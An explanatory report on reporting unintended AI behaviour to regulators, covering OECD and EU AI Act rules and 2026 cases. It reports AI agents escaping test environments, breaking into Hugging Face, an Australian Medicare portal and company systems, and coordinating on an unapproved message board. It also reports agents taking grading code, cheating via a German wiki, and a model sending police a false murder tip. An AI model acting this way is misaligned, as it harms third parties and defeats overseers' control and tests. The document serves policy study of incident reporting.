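# Reporting unintended AI behaviour to regulators in several countries

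## What is unintended AI behaviour, and what does reporting it involve?

Unintended AI behaviour is an action by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user asked for or wanted, whether or not it did harm. One example is a chatbot making up a drug dose. Another is an AI agent leaving its developer's test and acting on somebody else's website. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web, running code or filling in forms. Reporting unintended behaviour means telling a public authority what the system did and what resulted. Some laws require this, but much reporting is voluntary. The rules differ from country to country, while frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test and sell them across borders.

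The subject drew wide attention in 2026, when agents from several developers escaped their tests and got into the systems of companies and public agencies. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report after such an event, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### Incident, hazard and near miss

Whether behaviour is unintended depends on what people wanted, but most official definitions start from harm. The usual reference point is a set of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD experts and officials spent more than 18 months on these definitions, according to the organisation's *Name it to tame it*.

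Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
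- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of these. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They also include circumstances in which nothing has nearly gone wrong yet, such as a model that tends to delete files but is still in the laboratory.

The four harms are defined broadly, so health includes mental health, and property includes an organisation's money and reputation. Harm can also occur before a model is released, for instance if a developer infringes copyright in training it. Perset and Aranda place two categories above the ordinary incident. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, while a disaster may exceed a community's capacity to cope. The definitions don't bind governments, so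 each country can choose which incidents and hazards it wants reported.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident and finds two approaches. The OECD and the EU's AI Act tie an incident to harm that has happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm". The paper leaves open whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. EU rules for the financial sector already group related incidents that share a root cause (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026), but AI has no settled practice.

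### Misuse, software faults and break-ins

In misuse, a person wants the bad result. If a fraudster asks a model for a convincing letter and gets one, the model's behaviour is not unintended in the sense used above. The fraud can still be an AI incident, because the OECD's "use" includes deliberate misuse. Much unintended behaviour, however, never becomes an incident.

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software fault by finding and correcting the faulty line. Unsafe behaviour in a general-purpose model is probabilistic, so the same request may go well ninety-nine times and badly once, and there is no single line to correct. Harm-based definitions mostly do not distinguish between the two, since "malfunction" covers both as long as an AI system is involved. But *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting form for the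 OECD on which the person filing the report states how the system relates to the event: as a direct cause, as a contributing factor, through a failure to act, through over-reliance or misuse, through human error, or through a breach of law by a system that otherwise worked. More than one answer may apply.

In a break-in, outsiders attack the AI system, for example to steal the model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) distinguishes safety measures, which protect people from the AI system, from security measures, which protect the AI system from people. An incident can involve both safety and security failures, as when a user defeats a model's safeguards with a crafted prompt and property damage follows. If an AI agent breaks into another company's server, the agent's developer has had a safety failure and the other company has had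 a security failure, and each may have to report to a different authority.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer tells an agent to complete a practice copy of a business registration form. The practice page fails to load, so the agent finds the government's live site and files the form there. The page failure is an ordinary software fault, but the filing is unintended behaviour, with no misuse or outside attacker involved. The event is probably a near miss if a clerk deletes the filing the next morning, but it is an incident if the agency registers a false company in a real person's name. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case from 2026, in which a model under test at Anthropic filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site. The State Department processed none of them. Anthropic's *Investigating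 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls such cases "unintended model actions", a term that also does not depend on harm.

A model might give its evaluators a false account of its own work during a safety test, with no effect outside the test. This behaviour is unintended unless the evaluators asked the model to deceive them. It caused no harm, so it is not an OECD incident, and "near miss" fits poorly because no harm was close. It is still a hazard, because a developer who believes the false account may release a model that should have been withheld. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good scores, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this. California's law makes some deception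 of developers reportable even where nobody has suffered harm, so the OECD's terms cannot be used to predict what a given statute covers.

The third case is a chatbot that tells a man he can safely double his dose of heart medicine. If he does so and falls ill, that is an incident, and if he dies, it is a serious incident. If a pharmacist stops him, it is a near miss. If he had lied to the chatbot to get a lethal dose for someone else, it would be misuse. If the chatbot had copied the dose from a database with a misplaced decimal point, the cause would be an ordinary fault, or a break-in if an intruder had moved the decimal point. The developer may not be able to tell which of these happened on the day it first hears of the event.

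### The five parts of a reporting duty

Almost any duty to report can be described by who must report, what event qualifies, when the deadline starts and ends, which body receives the report, and who else may see it.

The law usually requires the developer or provider to report, because that company holds the logs, but the company does not always know about the behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Once a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download, it can no longer see what the copies do, which is why Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain.

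A reporting threshold is the test an event must meet before it has to be reported. A low threshold floods the agency with reports, and a vague or badly drafted one encourages companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim give an example from data protection. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from notification, and companies then gave no notice even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that required notification in such cases, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Most AI thresholds require actual harm. The August 2026 survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no instrument with a binding duty to report near misses.

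A reporting deadline has a length and a trigger, which is the event that starts the clock, and the trigger can matter more. Suppose an agent misbehaves on 1 June, an engineer notices on 12 June, and the company's lawyers conclude on 20 June that the event must be reported. A fifteen-day limit would expire on 16 June, 27 June or 5 July, depending on which of those events starts the clock. Staged reporting makes the deadline easier to meet, because the company can send a short first notice and then fuller reports as it learns more. Wei and Heim think this may suit severe AI incidents, because the systems are complex and investigations take time. After one of its agents breached an Australian government portal, OpenAI said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal inquiry to finish.

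The last question is whether a report can be passed to another agency or government (onward sharing), published, or disclosed in court. A company that does not know who will read its report has reason to write it cautiously.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a checklist to judge a whole country rather than a single duty. It includes some of the same elements: an official channel, a legal obligation, explicit coverage of near misses, and formal arrangements for sharing reports or notifying the public. It also has two tests of practice, both of which a country with a statute can fail: whether the government has published records of specific incidents since 2024, and whether it has responded to cases in public databases.

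### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, rail and dams, and identified seven ways in which the reporting systems differ.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments at various levels |
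| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory by law |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open; confidential; anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

In the fourth row, a hazard is a condition of the system itself, such as the tendency to delete files, which is narrower than the OECD's use of the word. It becomes a situation when somebody connects the system to the outside world. If the model then tries to delete a customer's records, the result is a near miss if a backup saves them and a harm event if there is no backup. Wei and Heim call both the near miss and the harm event "incidents", so their figures are not comparable with counts that use the OECD's definition.

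Timing is not one of the seven, although the paper discusses it, and a developer with an ongoing problem will ask about it early. The paper states other limits of the framework: the evidence comes from the United States, security incidents are largely outside its scope, and the costs of reporting are not weighed against its benefits.

### Why the purposes conflict

Governments collect reports to respond to emergencies, enforce the law, help the industry learn, and let the public hold companies to account. An emergency official who may have to warn a hospital needs a call within hours, even if much of the information later proves wrong. An enforcement lawyer needs names, preserved logs and an account that will withstand challenge. Engineers at rival companies don't need names but want technical detail, and they most want reports of near misses because these are far more common than harmful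 incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Public accountability requires publishing reports, which may reveal the weakness to other attackers.

The sharpest conflict is between learning and enforcement. Companies will hesitate to volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine them for it. Wei and Heim report that systems serving both goals are rare, and suggest building separate ones. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats its three subjects as distinct channels. This position suits companies that want to avoid penalties, and some evidence weighs against leniency. Identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% in US states that required companies to report data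 breaches to the attorney general, possibly because firms took more care.

Reporting an incident also does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require incidents to be independently investigated, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

### Who receives the reports

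Four kinds of public body matter most for AI. Market regulators supervise products and can order changes or impose fines. In the EU, the regulator for general-purpose models is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Cybersecurity agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, deal with intrusions and can warn other likely victims. Emergency offices coordinate the response to disasters, and California chose its Office of Emergency Services to receive reports about frontier models. AI testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have staff who can understand the technical details of a report, but they usually cannot punish anyone.

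A report recipient's lack of regulatory power can be an advantage. US aviation has long sent its voluntary safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and Wei and Heim credit this arrangement with winning the trust of people who report. They add that a regulator may be reluctant to seek reports that make its own supervision look poor. Mandatory reports, in AI and other fields, still go mostly to regulators. Public databases run by private groups accept reports from anyone but often lack the technical detail that only a developer can supply.

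### Why one event concerns several countries

A developer in California might run an agent in a data centre in Ireland for a customer in Japan, and the agent might go beyond its instructions and alter records at a hospital in Australia. California may require a report because the developer is there, and Australia because the harm occurred there. Irish or EU authorities may take an interest because the computers are in Ireland or because the same model is sold in Europe. Japanese authorities may also take an interest because a customer there gave the agent its task, and perhaps because other customers there are exposed to the same fault. Each government applies its own reporting threshold and deadline, and may not know that the others have been notified.

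The person drafting the report may not know either. An agent can reach a server in a country that no one at the company chose, and finding the server's owner takes time. The OECD's form has an optional field for the countries where the incident occurred, but no separate field for where the developer or the computers are. The agency that receives a completed form may therefore be unable to tell from it which other governments are likely to want the same report.

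## What did AI agents do in 2026, and which governments were told?

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI and other developers then searched their old logs and found more cases, some months old. In several of these, the affected organisation had not noticed anything, so its government was unlikely to hear of the event unless the developer reported it.

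### Hugging Face

The OpenAI models were taking a test of their ability to find software vulnerabilities. They used a previously unknown flaw to leave the isolated test environment and then reached the systems that run Hugging Face's service, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the episode with OpenAI's permission and published its findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, had communicated on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the evaluation was scored, rather than the answers.

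Some of the behaviour stayed inside the company. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. No outside organisation could have detected this or complained about it.

The break-in happened in July, and OpenAI told the public that same month, at most three weeks later. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI also published a technical report and notified the EU's AI Office, but they do not date the notice. Whether EU law required the notice is disputed. This is the only one of the four cases here that the developer made public within weeks.

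### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case is the best documented because on 23 November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from these documents, with all times in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in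 AI safety* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and that the government said the agent had not reached any personal information.

OpenAI did not know about the breach at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company wrote to Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, using an address that the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.

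Nobody at the agency saw the email that day. The cybersecurity team found it at 2.12pm on Friday, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and began checking the claim properly on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September it confirmed the vulnerability. The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI is responsible for most of the 92 days between the breach and that point, but more than a week of the delay occurred within the Australian government, after the agency received the report and before the offices that would have to respond were told.

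The wording of the email may have slowed the agency's response. OpenAI's security team described a "security vulnerability" and explained that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. The model had read parts of internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. The agency's staff first treated the email much as they would any outside tip about a weak server, by checking whether the weakness was real, although the email also contained the more unusual news that a foreign company's AI agent had already used the weakness.

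Tilo (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches*, reports that besides Services Australia, OpenAI notified the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. Australia therefore received four notices over two weeks, at federal and state level. By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

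Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach to the public in the week of 21 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long. OpenAI apologised on 28 September and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

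### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed two unrelated events together on 9 October. In one, AI agents filed the 20 visa applications with the US State Department. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that all were for nonimmigrant visas, and dates one to May and the other 19 to August. According to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026), the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. If Anthropic had noticed the first application in May, it could have corrected the test before the August filings.

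In the other event, Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police page that had a form for witnesses to an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer, and it asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts.

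The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Meanwhile, the police had it in their records without knowing that it was false or that a machine had written it.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and at most 11 more to tell the police, since it had notified every agency involved by 9 October. A law that counts from discovery would therefore be fairly lenient towards Anthropic, whereas the police counted from the day the tip arrived. Both ways of counting are reasonable. A detective who had followed up the tip in August would have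 lost the same time whether or not Anthropic knew about it.

Anthropic told more parts of government than OpenAI did in Australia, and seemingly in a more orderly way. Anthropic says the websites belonged to federal, state and local bodies, and that it notified each of them and briefed the White House. The White House responded by demanding that developers disclose such behaviour at once. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch similar behaviour.

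Anthropic's published account did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It referred to the Philadelphia police only as "a police department", but they identified themselves in a statement the same day.

### Gemini and three companies

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May during a test of its cybersecurity abilities by Irregular, an outside laboratory. ABC News reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google confirmed this after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

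Fischer and Presta say Google told the public after nearly two months, probably counting from when Google learned of the break-ins rather than from when they happened. ABC News lists events from the latest to the earliest, and its order puts Google's confirmation later than a similar one from Meta, which came about a week after Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July. By then the break-ins were already more than two months old. The ABC News entry on the case mentions no notice to a government.

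Anthropic had a similar problem in tests run with the same laboratory, and handled it faster. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, they extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July.

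Here too, a quick response after discovery did not make up for slow detection. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. Its post describes notices to Irregular, the three organisations and PyPI, a public software registry where one model had placed malicious code, but it does not mention a government.

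### Dates and delays

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Notice to a public body | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | EU AI Office | OpenAI's announcement, 21 July |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days after the event) | Services Australia, 10 September (29 days after OpenAI knew) | The Prime Minister, week of 21 September |
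| Anthropic and the visa applications | May and August | By 9 October | State Department, by 9 October | Anthropic's report, 9 October |
| Anthropic and the police tip | 18 July | 28 September (72 days after the event) | Philadelphia police, by 9 October (at most 11 days after Anthropic knew) | Anthropic's report and a police statement, 9 October |
| Google and three companies | May | Probably about two months before the public | None mentioned by ABC News | Google's confirmation, after a newspaper's inquiry |

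Most of these dates come only from the developers. The exception is the Medicare case, where Australian documents agree with OpenAI's account that it became aware of the behaviour in mid-August and reported it on 10 September. In the Medicare and police tip cases, the only two for which both intervals are known, the developer took longer to notice the behaviour than to report it. A shorter legal deadline starting at discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by up to four weeks, but would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

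### How many other cases were there?

Williams reports that by early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The number of break-ins may be different, because agents may have visited one organisation several times, and OpenAI notified at least one body whose case fell below its own threshold for disclosure. The figure also does not show how many recipients were public bodies, or how many countries they were in.

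A developer's total for unintended AI behaviour can depend heavily on whether it counts incidents, runs or affected machines. In its July review, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It counted three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. In one incident, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the malicious code during the hour or so that it was available. Anthropic's total could therefore be three, six or more than 15. A government comparing two developers' totals would need to know what each had counted.

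In September OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The agents had read public information on the sites, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised them. ABC News reports that on the same day the research lab Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The next day OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models.

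OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to cheat in tests. Company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach, according to a Reuters report carried in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters published the story.

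Any total will also keep changing because the searches take a long time. In early October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to help its models review around 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI knew of no other cybersecurity events involving Australian websites but might still find some. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none.

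### Why OpenAI waited

In Australia, OpenAI intended to give the affected agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Kwon told the hearing that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to them. Waiting has some merit, because a first report may name the wrong system or overstate what an agent took, and a mistaken warning can harm an agency by leading it to shut down a public service.

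The argument is weaker for the Medicare breach than it might be elsewhere. By 12 August OpenAI knew enough to record the incident internally. Once Services Australia staff had read the email, they confirmed the flaw within a few days, while OpenAI's wider review was still under way. In the meantime the flaw remained on a public website, where someone else could have found it. The agency could have fixed it without knowing how many other organisations the agents had visited.

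In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the agencies informed as it learned more. Kwon told the hearing that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and that OpenAI had learned this from facing a new situation. The company now says it will report such incidents immediately.

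The German case suggests a less defensible reason for delay, because executives busy with one incident put off disclosing another. A company reviewing a large backlog of old logs is likely to find several incidents at once, and its staff will then have the least time to write to each affected party.

### Whom to contact

Kwon testified that OpenAI chose a technical inbox because its staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their "technical counterparties" (reported by White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He said that, in retrospect, it would have been more appropriate to tell government officials directly. He also spoke of going through "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government would know.

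Using the inbox made some sense, because agencies set up such addresses so that outsiders can report weaknesses to the people who will repair them. The email did eventually reach those people, but OpenAI was wrong to rely on the inbox alone. A security team may have no standing instruction to call the Prime Minister's office when the intruder is an American company's software. Australia's AI Safety Institute was an obvious alternative, but it heard about the breach from within the government, well over a week late.

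Anthropic had less difficulty with the visa applications and the police tip, where the public bodies were all American, like the company itself, and it could brief the White House. Its July incidents were harder. Even with a named victim and a team working on the problem, Anthropic had failed to reach one of the three organisations by the time it published.

### Who decided what was serious

In each of the four cases, the developer judged for itself how serious the event was, and that judgement shaped what it told others. In Australia, the agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet OpenAI's own disclosure thresholds, and the institute was the last to hear about it, 97 days after the event. A security team would find this odd, because the failed attempt came just before the successful one and was part of the same run of behaviour. An early warning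 about the failed attempt could have led the government to look for the successful one.

Anthropic said its October cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe, in terms of alignment and security, than the break-ins it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. That ranking is defensible as a judgement of the models' behaviour, since filling in a form is less serious than stealing login details, but it does not measure what mattered to the recipients. The Philadelphia police had received a false witness statement in an open murder case, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

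## What must developers report in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident, which leaves developers less room to decide what counts as one. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report them to national authorities.

As of early December 2026, only Article 55 matters in practice. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A later law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, which very probably delays Article 73 too.

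### Models and systems

A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, can do many different tasks. A system is a product, such as a program that screens job applicants. The provider must report, meaning the company that puts the model or system on the market under its own name.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and their failures could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, and the safety components of products such as medical devices.

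One event can fall under both articles. Suppose a recruitment company builds a screening program on OpenAI's model, and the program rejects every applicant over fifty. Once Article 73 applies, the recruitment company would report to the authority in each member state where this happened. If OpenAI knew about the model's part in the incident, it might have to tell the AI Office.

The two articles also treat location differently. A report under Article 73 goes to the country where the incident occurred. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the exact place is unknown, the Commission's draft guidance uses the business location of the deployer, the organisation using the system. Under Article 55, reports go to the AI Office, and the article does not mention where the incident occurred, so a developer could owe the AI Office a report about harm in Australia. It is unclear how far the AI Office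 would insist on this.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
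- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's list resembles the OECD's, but its threshold is higher. The OECD counts any injury as an incident, whereas the Act requires serious harm. Under the Act, an interruption to a power grid must also be irreversible.

The words "directly or indirectly" extend the definition to cases where a person acts on what the system produces. A surgical robot that cuts an artery causes harm directly. A hospital program causes harm indirectly if it ranks an urgent patient too low, a doctor follows the ranking, and the patient dies while waiting. The Act sets no limit on how long the causal chain can be. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act's approach to seriousness as vague compared with the OECD's.

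The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 narrows some of these terms. An infringement of fundamental rights would be reportable only if it was significant and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). For damage to property, the relevant factors include the significance of what was damaged and whether the damage is permanent (Taylor Wessing, 2025). For the environment, the draft refers to existing EU directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. The Commission wrote the draft for high-risk systems, but Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident, so the draft is a useful indication for model developers too, though they cannot rely on it.

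### The timetable in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The deadlines in the middle column below come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way of complying with the Act. The right-hand column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, which reproduces the law.

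| Event or report | Code of Practice (models, Article 55) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a "widespread infringement" |
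| Interim reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | No fixed interval |
| Final report | Within 60 days after resolution | No fixed date |

These deadlines are maximums. Article 73 requires providers to report immediately once they have established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Code allows late reports "in exceptional circumstances" but does not define them.

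The reporting periods also start at different points. Under the Code, the period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. News of a break-in at another company would not start the period for a developer that did not know its own agents were responsible. Under Article 73, the period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident itself, or in some cases when the deployer does. A provider could therefore lose several days if a customer notices the problem and does not tell the provider.

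Neither reporting period starts when the event happens, so the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach would not count. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them or to the authorities. Developers can largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to search their own logs, although OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their cases there.

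The initial report has to cover seven things, as far as the developer knows them:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on the model's role;
6. what the developer has done or will do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer records any missing information as missing. It can leave the analysis of root causes for a later report, along with any related pattern in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss alone does not require a report under this timetable.

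An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The final report is due within 60 days of that point, so a slow repair postpones it, but the developer must still send updates every four weeks in the meantime. A developer can combine several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the earliest one. This would help a company that finds a batch of similar old cases in its logs, provided they happened close together. The developer must keep the records for at least five years.

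The Commission has also published a reporting template for models with systemic risk. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal suggests that the template should have a clear field for whether a report is initial, interim or final. The firm also says the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a developer writing a first report with partial facts, but it is not a safe harbour, because the AI Office could still use those facts in an investigation.

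### Who has signed the Code?

When the Commission published its first list in August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting timetable. Meta had refused to sign. The Commission's July 2026 list of more than 180 signatories is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

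Article 55 binds both Meta and OpenAI. A company that has not signed the Code must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For incident reporting, such a company cannot rely on the Code's five-day or fifteen-day limit and must instead show that it reported "without undue delay". It might be able to defend a report made on the twentieth day, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the delay was justified. Its case would be easier to make if it followed the Code's timetable anyway.

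Signing the Code also does not make it legally binding. A signatory that misses the five-day limit has not necessarily breached Article 55, though the missed deadline would be strong evidence of undue delay.

### Article 73, its guidance and its start date

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. According to its page *AI Act* (2025), the Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, almost eight weeks late, and took comments until 7 November. The page presents the text only as a draft, so companies should treat it as provisional. One stated aim was to align EU reporting with the OECD's framework.

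Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the guidelines are unprepared for incidents that involve several agents. Article 73 requires a provider to establish a link between "the AI system" and the incident. But if agents from three companies interact and a payment network fails, each provider may see only its own agent, behaving normally, and none may know enough to report.

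Article 73 also allows the provider to send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, for example by retraining it. Once notified, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must also notify the Commission immediately.

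Article 73 requires providers of certain high-risk systems to report only infringements of fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty on them. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. The report under the other law covers deaths, injuries and damage, so it replaces only part of what providers would otherwise report under Article 73.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text still shows that date. On 30 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, had postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The new date for high-risk systems built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

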